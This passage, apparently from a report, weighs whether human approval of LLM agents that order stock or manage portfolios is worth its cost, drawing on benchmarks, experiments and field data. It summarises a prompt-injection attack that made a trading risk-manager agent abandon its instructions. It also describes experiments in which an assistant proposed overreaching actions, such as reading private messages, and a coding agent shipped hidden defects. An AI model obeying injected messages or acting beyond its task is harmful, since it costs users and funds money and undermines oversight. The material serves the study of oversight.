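The choice of model mattered most. Running the chain with GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, cost more than twice the student average, while running it with GPT-5 mini, from 2025, cost a third less. Two other models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke the ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. Rewording the agents' goal raised costs by 22% for GPT-5 mini and by 70% for the small Qwen model, according to the table, although the text describes the effect as negligible for the more advanced models. A company should therefore probably retest an agent after any change to its instructions.

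### The same agent, thirty times

Long and colleagues studied reliability in a 25-week version of the game because its length gives errors more time to build up. In the table of results, variation is the standard deviation across the 30 runs as a share of the average.

| Who places the orders | Average cost | Highest cost | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student teams (six teams, one game each) | $6,239 | $14,755 | no repeated runs |
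| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a budget cap | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

The paper gives the student average as $6,739, but the costs it lists average $6,239. Its text also gives the highest variation as 45%, but its table shows 52% for Llama 4 Maverick.

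GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average, although demand, instructions and starting stock were identical every time. Its average also looks worse when compared with the median student team, which spent $3,528, or about 10% less. The students had bad outcomes too, including a team with a cost of $79,878.50 that is excluded from the student average. But their results varied because different people were playing, and a company can find out which of its planners are good. GPT-5 mini's results varied even though the same agent played every game, so a manager who sees it play one excellent game learns little about how it will do in the next.

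### The agent bullwhip

Long and colleagues call the growth of this instability along the chain the agent bullwhip. They measure it by comparing each company with the one below it:

Ψₖ(t) = Varᵣ(qₖ,ₜ) / Varᵣ(qₖ₋₁,ₜ)

Here qₖ,ₜ is the order that company k places in week t, and Varᵣ is the variance of that order across repeated runs of the same game. Company k − 1 is one step closer to the public. A ratio above 1 means that company k's orders vary more from run to run than those of company k − 1.

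Suppose that in week 15 of five runs, the wholesaler orders 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9 cases, a variance of 0.4. The distributor orders 4, 8, 8, 8 and 12, a variance of 6.4, so the ratio of the variances is 16. Both companies order eight cases on average, so the averages alone would not reveal the problem.

The ordinary bullwhip effect is measured by comparing variance over the weeks of a single game, while the agent bullwhip depends on variation between runs. A factory that doubled every change in its incoming orders would cause an ordinary bullwhip, but no agent bullwhip if it did this identically in every run. Its planners could predict the overreaction and correct for it, which they can't do if the agent reacts differently each time.

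In the runs with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in week 15 barely varied from run to run, while the distributor's and the factory's varied widely. The variation also grew over time within each company, because an unusual order changes the stock and backlog that the agent sees in later weeks. When Long and colleagues kept public demand at four cases throughout, the orders still diverged, so the agents themselves must have caused the variation.

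A simplified mathematical model shows how small errors grow. Each company forecasts demand by giving a weight λ to the latest order it received, and aims for enough stock to cover θ weeks of that forecast. The target also contains a random error. Variance then grows at each step up the chain by a factor of at least:

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

With λ = 0.2 and θ = 3, Γ is 2.6. If the random error has a variance of 1 at every company, the variance of the retailer's orders is at least 2 and that of the factory's is at least 56. The agents are equally erratic, but the factory's orders vary more because its agent receives the others' errors and adds its own.

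### Why voting did not help

A common way to make a language model's answers more consistent is to ask the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 answers per order, then with 100, but the orders still varied widely between runs and some were still extreme.

They attribute this to the agents' lack of a sound ordering policy. The model overreacts to backlogs and neglects beer already on its way, and further answers repeat the same reasoning. This can only be part of the explanation, since an agent that made the same mistake every time would place the same orders in every run. Some randomness must remain after the vote, which could happen if 8 cases and 20 cases were almost equally likely answers, because the vote could then go either way.

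The supply chain magnifies whatever randomness remains. In the simplified model, halving the random variance at every company lowers the factory's minimum variance from 56 to 28, but the factory's orders vary as much relative to the retailer's as before. A company therefore shouldn't treat an ordering agent's repeated checks of its own answer as a substitute for review.

### A budget cap and further training

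The budget cap worked better. It limited the agents' total spending to twice the total public demand, so an agent that was short of beer couldn't place an enormous order. In the 20-week game, it cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but only by a reported 3% for Qwen. Over 25 weeks, it cut Qwen-3 4B's costs by 22%, more than halved the variation between runs, and lowered the highest cost by 45%.

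The cap is a hard limit that requires no change to the model. It reduces the cost of the agent's worst forecasts but doesn't improve the forecasts themselves. Setting it is harder outside a simulation, because an importer doesn't know next season's total demand. Long and colleagues warn that a loose cap gives little protection, while a tight one stops the agent from responding to a real surge in demand. A well-set cap also makes approval less useful, because a reviewer has fewer expensive orders to catch.

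Long and colleagues also trained the model further. They simulated groups of games, compared their costs, and made the model more likely to repeat the decisions that led to lower costs. They trained it on random demand and then tested it on the standard pattern. Average cost fell to $952, about 40% below the best of the six student teams, and no agent ordered 100 cases or more. Adding the budget cap to the trained model improved results only slightly.

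In that experiment, all four agents used one model that had learned from all four positions. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each position on its own costs, the results were worse than with no training. They attribute the difference to system-wide cost information. However, they also scored the shared model's orders by the later costs of the company that placed each one, so learning from all four positions may explain the difference instead. Either way, independent companies that each train their own ordering agent could make their shared supply chain less stable.

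### A formula and a model make different mistakes

While the Beer Game tests how agents coordinate, InventoryBench, the benchmark in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tests how well one agent orders one product. It has 1,320 problems, 720 with artificial demand and 600 based on real data. Demand can jump, drift or follow the seasons. Deliveries can arrive immediately, after a fixed wait or after a random one, and some orders never arrive. Customers who find no stock don't come back for it later.

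The conventional approach estimates the average and spread of demand from past data and uses a formula to set a stock target. The target depends on the cost of running out and the cost of storing unsold units. If a lost sale costs $4 in profit and an unsold unit costs $1 to store, the stock should cover demand in 4 / (4 + 1) = 80% of cases.

This formula alone scored 0.445 on a normalised measure of profit. Gemini 3 Flash, a model from late 2025, scored 0.494 when it made every decision itself. When it saw the formula's recommendation and could override it, it scored 0.538, which is 21% above the formula and 9% above the model alone. When the model estimated demand and the formula calculated the order, the score was 0.501, too close to the model's own score to be a clear improvement. The benchmark also covers Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini.

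The formula goes wrong when the future doesn't resemble the past. It can't anticipate seasonal demand, such as for swimwear in summer, or detect that a supplier has lost an order. The model handles such cases better, but it can fail to account for stock in transit, especially when deliveries take a long time. It sometimes mistakes noise for a shift in demand, and it adjusts too little to the relative costs of running out and overstocking.

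A planner who supervises both should check whether conditions have changed when the formula is ordering, and check the arithmetic when the model is. An agent that fails to count 40 containers already at sea may order 40 more and give a sensible-sounding reason. Comparing the order with the formula's figure would quickly reveal that mistake.

### Agents that pick shares

In a portfolio test, the return is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because a rising market makes almost any choice of shares look good. A useful test therefore compares the agent with a simple alternative, such as buying and holding an index of the whole market.

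Three tests from 2025 used models of that year, including GPT-5. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replayed the market from March to June 2025 for 20 large American companies. Each model started with $100,000 and traded daily, and the results are averages of three runs. *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) let six models trade at current market prices in October and November 2025 without human intervention. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) followed 21 models for 50 trading days from August to October 2025 as they traded shares and bet on events in prediction markets.

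| Test and market | Agents' returns | Simple benchmark | Agents above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| StockBench, US shares | −2.8% to 2.5% | 0.4% | 8 of 13 |
| AI-Trader, US shares | −0.1% to 9.6% | 1.9% | 3 of 6 |
| AI-Trader, Chinese shares | −3.9% to 1.3% | 1.7% | 0 of 6 |
| AI-Trader, cryptocurrencies | −18.6% to −12.2% | −14.3% | 1 of 6 |
| LiveTradeBench, US shares | 1.8% to 6.3% | none in the results table | unknown |
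| LiveTradeBench, prediction markets | −57.6% to 20.5% | none in the results table | unknown |

All 21 models made money on shares in LiveTradeBench, but without a market benchmark for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the market as a whole rather than the models' trading. Seventeen of them lost money in the prediction markets. GPT-4.1 had the best result in shares but lost a third of its money on predictions, so success in one market is poor evidence that an agent can trade in another.

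StockBench's abstract states that most models struggle to beat a buy-and-hold benchmark, but its results table shows that most did beat it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of trading agents by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), explains that an earlier version of StockBench reached the opposite conclusion from the revised one. The table is a weak basis for optimism because the top-ranked model, Kimi K2, beat the benchmark by 1.5 percentage points, while its three runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The test also ignores trading costs. In a separate comparison, every agent trailed the benchmark from January to April 2025, when prices fell, and beat it from May to August, when they rose.

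Fan and colleagues show how much an agent's performance can depend on one piece of news. On October 10, 2025, DeepSeek-V3.1 found reports of new American tariffs, cut technology shares from about 99% of its portfolio to 70%, and avoided part of a sharp fall. Two weeks later, the model missed a rally in China after relying on a single news report without checking it against anything else. A fund manager reviewing either decision would have seen a confident explanation based on the news.

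LiveTradeBench also gives a rough estimate of how waiting for approval would affect returns. Yu and colleagues recalculated the agents' returns as if each new portfolio had taken effect some days late. Delay lowered returns by about 2% in prediction markets, but in shares a two-day delay raised them very slightly. A manager could therefore have spent two days reviewing each of these agents' share portfolios with almost no effect on returns. The result for shares also suggests that the agents' choices contained little information about the next few days.

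### Luck, skill and following rules

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested newer models much more thoroughly. The six models included the mid-size 2026 models GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. Every week, the agent could trade shares in 56 large American companies. In 91 runs, Wang replayed the rising market of 2026, the long fall of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020, charging realistic trading costs.

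Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026, the best and worst models were 8.7 points apart, so choosing a model after running each one once would have depended partly on luck.

Wang calculated each run's alpha to separate skill from exposure to the market. Alpha is the return left after subtracting what the portfolio's general leanings would have earned. If shares beat cash by 10 points and an agent keeps 80% of the fund in shares, it should beat cash by 8 points without any skill. If it beats cash by 9, the extra point is alpha. Wang also adjusted for whether the agent favoured small companies, growth companies or recent winners. None of the 91 runs had an alpha statistically distinguishable from zero. In the median run, the portfolio's leanings accounted for 78% of the return. A simple trend-following rule made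 more money than every agent.

Other recent evidence is similar. In *LiveOption* (2026), the typical return from trading options was negative in every task. The two groups of deployed agents described in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) showed no ability to predict which way prices would move. Ren and colleagues cite FINSABER, a test covering 20 years and more than 100 shares, in which the advantages that earlier studies had reported largely disappeared.

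These results concern choosing investments, which is harder than the rebalancing agent's task of returning a fund to a set target. Wang's most relevant result is therefore about whether an agent follows instructions. When GPT-5.6 Luna was told to hold 30% in cash in uncertain or threatening markets, the share of the portfolio in stocks was 30.3 percentage points lower than without the rule, and it was lower in all six pairs of runs. This supports letting an agent carry out a person's investment policy more than letting it write one.

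Repeatability can still be a problem. *Replayable Financial Agents*, an experiment described by Ren and colleagues, reran agents more than 4,700 times on identical inputs. The strongest models gave the same result between 50% and 96% of the time. Small models were almost perfectly repeatable, but only 20% to 42% accurate. A supervisor who gets the same answer twice from an agent has therefore learned very little about whether it is right.

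### When the model remembers the test

A replay of past markets has a further weakness, because a language model's training text may describe what happened next. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved during 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It gave the right direction 75% of the time, and its ranking of the price moves had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual ranking. For periods after the training cutoff, the date when the model's training text ends, the correlation fell to 0.25, which was not clearly different from zero.

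*Profit Mirage* (2025) examined how much such leaks inflate trading agents' results. According to Ren and colleagues, it found that the agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62% after the cutoff. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of cash, divided by how much returns vary. Some of the fall may reflect different market conditions, given how much StockBench's results differed between falling and rising markets.

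Hiding company names is another way to estimate how much a model's returns depend on memory. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a test on Chinese shares, GPT-5.5 had a median return of −0.15% when it could see the names and −1.43% when it couldn't. Doubao Seed 2.0's median fell from −2.97% to −4.07%. Names also tell a model what a company does, so this gap doesn't measure memory alone either.

Careless handling of dates can make a backtest show a false profit, even for a rule that uses no language model. Wang tested buying shares after good headlines and selling after bad ones. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by calendar date, because it could trade at the market's close on news that came out later that evening. With correct times, it lost 0.07% per trade. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 trading systems, of which only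 50 reported keeping their data in proper time order and only 47 reported including trading costs. A fund that relies on a published backtest to estimate an agent's error rate is likely to underestimate it and supervise the agent too little.

### What a reviewer would change

Only one of these tests, a classroom experiment that accompanies InventoryBench, includes a person who can approve or stop an action. The others can't measure what share of mistakes a human reviewer would catch or how many good decisions the reviewer would block. Tests with simulated reviewers, like Turan's, can't measure this either.

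The reported costs also don't show which mistakes a person could catch. A planner would probably question an order for 100 cases when eight is normal, but might approve an order for 12 that ignores four cases already on the way. If most of the losses come from orders that are far too large, a quick review or a spending cap would prevent them. If they come from many slightly wrong orders, approval would take a lot of time and prevent little. Finding out would require checking the logs order by order, and even that would give only a rough answer, because each corrected order changes the stock level on which the agent bases its next decision.

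Simulations also leave out safeguards and dangers that exist in real markets. A real factory might call to check with a distributor whose order had suddenly grown tenfold. LiveTradeBench leaves out a danger by assuming that an agent's trades don't move prices, which is reasonable for a small account but could be badly wrong for a large fund selling in a hurry.

An agent with sole responsibility for safety is also an obvious target for attack. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, by Ren and colleagues, describes an attack on teams of trading agents that used messages designed to make the risk manager agent abandon its instructions. The attack reversed the risk manager's decision on more than 95% of the days when a reversal was possible. Teams that decided by majority vote resisted longer, but also failed once the attacker controlled most of the voters.

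## Experiments: what people add when they supervise

Measuring what a supervisor adds takes an experiment with people.

### Ordering stock with an agent's advice

The most direct test for supply chains is a classroom experiment that Baek, Fu, Ma and Peng report in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, the paper that also introduces their InventoryBench. Sixty-nine people played a web game in which they ordered stock for up to three products with real sales histories. In every period, they saw a description of the product, the stock on hand and on its way, the profit per sale, the storage cost and recent demand. They played each product in a different mode, which was randomly assigned.

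In the first mode, the participant saw a conventional formula's recommended order and then entered an order. In the second, a language model received the formula's figure, and the participant saw both recommendations and the model's reasons before entering an order. In the third, the model placed the orders, and the participant could write guidance for it every four periods. The score is profit as a share of what a retailer would earn by meeting all demand without storing any leftover units.

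| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Person, with the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| Person, with the formula's and the model's advice | 0.534 |
| Model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Model alone, with the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| Formula alone | 0.376 |

Baek and colleagues tested four of the differences, and all four were statistically significant. People who had the model's advice did better than people who had only the formula's advice, people who guided the model, and the model alone. People who had the formula's advice also did better than the formula alone. The researchers did not test whether guidance improved on the model alone, but the guided model scored slightly lower, so there is no sign that it did.

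In this game, a person in the loop improved the agent's orders, but a person on the loop did not visibly improve them. The improvement over the model alone was 0.052, or $5,200 for a product on which a perfect retailer would earn $100,000. If a planner spends $15 of time on each of 50 orders, the reviews cost $750, much less than the gain. For a product with a perfect profit of $10,000, the gain would be only $520, less than the cost of the same reviews.

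Baek and colleagues compared the final orders with the model's recommendations to see how people helped. People often departed from the model right after a jump in demand. One product's supplier sometimes lost orders, but the formula kept counting them as stock on its way. The model did not always detect the losses, and in later periods people ordered more than it advised. People ordered fewer blazers than the model advised in summer and more than it advised as autumn approached.

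The model improves on the formula by detecting the same kinds of thing that people do, so a person seems to help mainly as a second reviewer who misses somewhat different things. The comparison shows where people disagreed with the model, but not how much profit each disagreement earned.

The players were volunteers in a class whose grades did not depend on how they played, and none of them had to review hundreds of orders a day for months. The experiment also tested only one kind of guidance, free text at fixed intervals. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger model or a better way to give guidance could narrow the gap or reverse it. A planner who could write to the agent as soon as an order went missing might do much better than one who had to wait for the next pause.

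### How many people gained

A higher average doesn't prove that any individual gained from working with the model. Suppose weak players copy the model and strong players ignore it. The average score can then exceed both the model's score and the average for people working alone, even though no player beats both the model and their own solo score. Baek and colleagues wanted to know how many people gained, but they could not observe the same person playing the same product both with and without the model.

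They compared two groups instead. Let a be the better of a person's score without the model and the model's own score, and let b be the person's score with the model's advice. A person gains if b is higher than a. For any score t:

share of people who gain ≥ A(t) − B(t)

Here A(t) is the share of people whose a is at most t, and B(t) is the share whose b is at most t. Suppose 80% of people have an a of at most 0.50, but 30% have a b of at most 0.50. Then 70% score above 0.50 with the model's advice, and 20% could have done so without it, so at least 50% gained from the advice. Baek and colleagues use the t that gives the largest A(t) − B(t).

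By this method, at least 60.5% of people gained on one product, 35.9% on the product with lost orders and 30.2% on the blazer. The two lower figures are uncertain. With only about 21 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of ten percentage points between identical groups, and because the method picks the largest gap, it can never give a negative estimate.

The bound also does not measure how many people lost. On the blazer, the average gain was −0.012, which is not clearly different from zero. If nearly a third of the players gained on that product, others must have done worse than they or the model would have done alone.

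### Why many human-AI teams do worse

Most experiments have been less favourable to human supervisors. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of these experiments resemble an approval gate.

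*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers, repeats the analysis for generative AI using 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of people alone and AI alone, although the second figure comes from only 171 results. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work. Still, the results point in the same direction as those of the first analysis, which included almost none of the same papers.

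These averages combine two opposite results, which helps reconcile them with the classroom result. In the 2024 analysis, the team beat both people and the AI working alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same screen and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI would have done better without them. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

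In the stock game, people with the model's advice scored 0.466 and the model alone scored 0.482. These scores were close enough that a player could reasonably hope to tell when the model was wrong. For the blazer, the model did at least as well as 70% of the people who played without it, and the average gain disappeared, as expected from the meta-analysis.

The kind of decision may matter too. The losses in the 2024 analysis came from tasks with a fixed set of options, such as "genuine" or "fake". Tasks in which people produced something open-ended showed a small gain that could be due to chance. A stock order falls in between, since a planner can change 40 units to 50 without rejecting the proposal. Approving or refusing a container booking is closer to the tasks that showed losses.

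It also helps if the person and the AI make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, which draws on more than 2,100 case descriptions, attributes the success of groups of people and AIs to errors that cancel out. If a planner and an agent both count a lost order as stock on its way, the planner's review won't catch the mistake.

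A supervisor's contribution could therefore shrink as agents improve. Once an agent orders clearly better than the planners do, letting them change its orders freely may reduce profit. Dividing the work might avoid this. In *AutoAnalysis*, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although this is a correlation. For example, the importer's planner could find out which customers can wait, and the rerouting agent could then choose the sailing. These averages also barely reflect rare disasters, so planners who make ordinary bookings slightly worse may still be worth having if they stop an occasional $40,000 mistake.

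### Investors who delegate

Experiments on investing mostly test whether people will let an algorithm decide at all. The idea that they won't goes back to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which found that forecasters often choose a human over a more accurate algorithm, especially after watching the algorithm perform. People lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

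Investors do not always behave this way. In a laboratory experiment at the University of Mannheim, participants chose ten times between an investment algorithm and a human fund manager. The manager was the participant who scored best on a test of financial knowledge and numeracy. After each choice, the algorithm and the manager both invested six times in either a safe bond or a risky share. At equal fees, 56% of participants began with the algorithm. The figure fell to 44% midway, then rose to 63% as evidence built up that the algorithm earned slightly more. Participants punished the algorithm no more than the manager for bad results.

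Participants were much worse at telling luck from skill. Even an investor who knew which choice was better would have picked the one that did worse in 30% of rounds. Participants still judged by results, especially the latest ones, without considering whether the decisions had been sensible. A fund manager who judges a rebalancing agent by last month's return makes the same mistake.

These participants gave up no control, because someone else invested for them either way. People seem more reluctant when an algorithm would replace their own decisions. Filiz's *Algorithm Aversion as an obstacle in the establishment of robo advisors* found that people consulted a robo-adviser (a program that recommends or manages investments) in only about 40% of cases, even when deciding for someone else.

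In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) offered people both an AI agent and a human agent. People delegated more to the AI than to the human, but they delegated too little to both, despite knowing that the agents performed better than they did. This suggests that many people want to decide for themselves.

Experience can reduce this reluctance. In Filiz's *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, people forecast whether a share price would rise or fall, and could get help from an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. Over 40 rounds with feedback, they became better judges of their own ability and more willing to use the algorithm.

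### A limited right to adjust

Giving people a little control over an algorithm may be enough to get them to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) rewarded people for accuracy and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. People chose the algorithm considerably more often if they could modify its forecasts, which improved their performance. This held even when the researchers severely restricted the changes.

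Gubaydullina, Judek and Lorenz found in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* that letting people make limited changes to an algorithm's output reduced their aversion to it more than letting them influence its input. Planners may therefore accept an agent more readily if they can change the orders it places than if they can only give it written guidance.

Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023), in *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, found something similar in an artificial stock market. Participants traded alone for one week and with an algorithm's help for another, then chose whether to keep the algorithm for the third. Few did, but they were more likely to keep one they could override.

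Letting planners change each of an ordering agent's orders by up to 10% might win their acceptance, but it would be a poor safeguard. A planner with only that power couldn't stop the agent from reordering 40 containers that are already at sea, so planners would also need the power to refuse an order. But more control can make results worse. *Controllability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) found in field data from a robo-adviser that control over the process raised clients' attention but lowered returns by 3.9 percentage points, because clients kept rebalancing by hand.

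People who are free to adjust a portfolio often compromise between their own choice and the AI's. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Each then received an AI recommendation, randomly chosen to be either aggressive or conservative. After seeing it, 81% revised their portfolios. Of these, 95% moved towards the recommendation, and they made about half of the suggested change.

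A supervisor who settles halfway between their own judgment and the AI's advice reduces the harm from bad advice, but also reduces the benefit of good advice just as much. If the rebalancing agent misreads the fund's 60% target for shares as 80%, a manager who averages the two leaves the fund with 70% in shares.

In Choi and colleagues' experiment, adding a short rationale had no detectable effect on how far people followed the advice. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026) showed real clients of a French robo-adviser the basis for their recommended level of risk, and this did not produce the expected rise in acceptance either.

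### How many planted errors people catch

The value of approval depends heavily on the share of problems the reviewer catches. Two experiments from 2026 measured something close to this by planting problems in an agent's work, though neither involved supply chains or portfolios.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people without software backgrounds spent a simulated day with an AI assistant. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

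People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, spending about eight seconds on each decision. Their results are close to those of the hypothetical planner in the cost model. But some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Most people allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Without that call, the group blocked about 68% of the other six actions.

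A second group decided only on the ten actions a language model referred to them, which included all seven problems. They blocked 53.9%. Removing harmless requests therefore didn't make people stricter about the rest, although with only 18 actions in the day, they had little time to get tired.

A third group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. This group blocked only 97 of 245 problem actions, or 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the problem actions they saw. Yan didn't establish why they were so lenient, and assigned some late recruits only to this group, so assignment was not fully random. The result still shows that an "ask" rule is just another approval gate. A fund that tells its agent to ask before large sales still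 has to decide on each one, which it could avoid by forbidding the agent to sell more than $1 million of shares a day.

In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people with at least basic programming skills each supervised a coding agent on six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in two. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%.

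Participants missed the rest even though they usually did some checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required check, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example revealed nothing, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have shown a nonzero balance. A planner could make the same kind of mistake by checking that an order is within budget but not whether the agent has counted the stock in transit.

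Participants also rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where they failed to fix the defect, so a company can't learn how often its reviewers catch defects by asking them. A better interface may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for reviewing an agent's steps, which helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not more accurate.

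Knowledge of the task helped more than familiarity with agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. Some of this improvement may come from practice, but it supports the proposal by Mitchell and colleagues to test reviewers with planted errors, provided the reviewers learn the results.

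The table applies these rates to the container bookings in the cost model, where approval costs $213 per booking.

| Experiment and group | Planted problems stopped | Loss prevented per booking at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yan, approval of every action | 60% | $477 |
| Yan, approval after a model's review | 54% | $431 |
| Yan, standing rules | 40% | $317 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, first round | 28% | $222 |
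| Dissanayake and colleagues, second round | 51% | $411 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners | 17% | $133 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers | 57% | $457 |

Approval would be worthwhile at most of these rates, but only barely at the first-round rate and not with beginners. Real reviewers might do worse, because errors were far more common in the experiments than they would be with a good agent. Yan planted problems in seven of 18 actions, and Dissanayake and colleagues planted them in four of six tasks.

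Even a short run of good work may make a reviewer less vigilant. Participants in the coding experiment fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence. To get a reliable figure for its own planners, a company would have to measure the share of errors they catch while errors are rare. That would require many bookings, because at an error rate of 2%, a thousand bookings contain only about 20 mistakes.

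## Field data from supply chains: how often planners override, and with what result

Company records show what planners do with automated advice on the job, when mistakes cost real money. Most of these records come from forecasting, ordering and pricing software that predates language-model agents. The software proposes a number, such as an order for 400 units, and the planner accepts or overrides it.

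A planner who reviews an agent's orders is in a similar position to one who reviewed older software's proposals. Both have limited time, some knowledge that the software lacks, and their own idea of what a good order looks like. Findings about when planners' changes help should therefore carry over to agents better than the override rates do. Those rates may differ because an agent explains its proposals, which may make planners more willing to accept them, and because it may already have read the email that a planner would once have relied on. An agent also carries out a series of actions, whereas the older software proposed one figure at a time.

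A search found no field studies from 2025 or 2026 of language-model agents that order stock or reroute shipments, though companies that run such agents probably hold the data. The closest recent trial, described in *ORPR* (2025), compared two ordering algorithms at the Chinese online retailer JD.com. In September 2025, a new model controlled orders for some products for 30 days while the company's existing algorithm ordered the rest. By October, the new model controlled 331 products. The trial does not show whether a planner would have improved the model's orders.

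### How often planners change the software's number

Planners at four companies based in Britain adjusted 75% of their software's sales forecasts on average, according to *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007). *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), a working paper on the same companies, shows that the three manufacturers adjusted most of their monthly forecasts, while the retailer adjusted few of its weekly ones. Because the retailer made far more forecasts, planners adjusted only 19% of the 66,068 forecasts in the data.

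*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines clearance sales at the fashion retailer Zara, where software recommended a price each week and a manager in each country made the final decision. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes a study by Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole of a car-parts retailer whose software recommended which parts each shop should stock.

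| Company | What the software proposed | Share that people changed |
|---|---|---|
| Food manufacturer | Monthly sales forecast | 92% |
| Drug manufacturer | Monthly sales forecast | 63% |
| Household products manufacturer | Monthly sales forecast | 61% |
| British retailer, two product groups | Weekly sales forecast | 14% and 8% |
| Zara, countries with its own shops | Clearance price | 39% |
| Zara, franchise countries | Clearance price | 54% |
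| Car-parts retailer, one product category | Parts to stock in each shop | 48% |

These planners did not simply approve the software's numbers. Most had done the job before the software arrived or had colleagues who had, and changing a number takes less nerve than refusing an action. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that some forecasters made tiny changes just to show they were still doing their job.

The retailer's low override rate may have more to do with workload than with trust. Its four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts a week, which left each of them about 22 seconds per forecast in a 40-hour week. Even if they had looked only at the 8% they changed, they would have had less than five minutes for each. A consultant also told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings adjust more of the forecasts they see early on and approve the later ones with little scrutiny. This is only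 an anecdote, but it suggests that a planner may override too much in the morning and, once tired, too little in the afternoon.

Reviews on this scale are expensive. The drug manufacturer held 17 forecast meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time, or $4,800 a month at the cost model's planner rate of $60 an hour.

### Why they change it

Habit seems to have been the main reason Zara's managers overrode the software. Before it was introduced, they cut a price when the stock looked likely to outlast the sale. The software maximised revenue, which can mean leaving some clothes unsold. Its median recommended cut was zero, while the managers' median cut was 19.9%. The chance that a manager departed from the recommendation rose by about 0.9 percentage points for each extra week the stock would take to sell out.

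Zara expected managers to follow the software without being told to, because their pay depended on revenue and the software had raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a 2008 pilot. In 2011 it added the revenue measure to their screens, with no clear effect. A year later it also showed managers their own result for the same week of the previous year. Adherence in the franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to countries where Zara owned the shops.

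The franchise managers who had followed the software least changed the most, by about 15 points, while those who had followed it most moved about five points the other way. Some of that convergence could be chance, since a manager with one unusual season tends to look more typical in the next. But the result suggests that planners need something to compare a figure with. A planner might be better able to judge an agent's estimate of $14,200 for a new sailing if the agent also showed what the last ten sailings cost.

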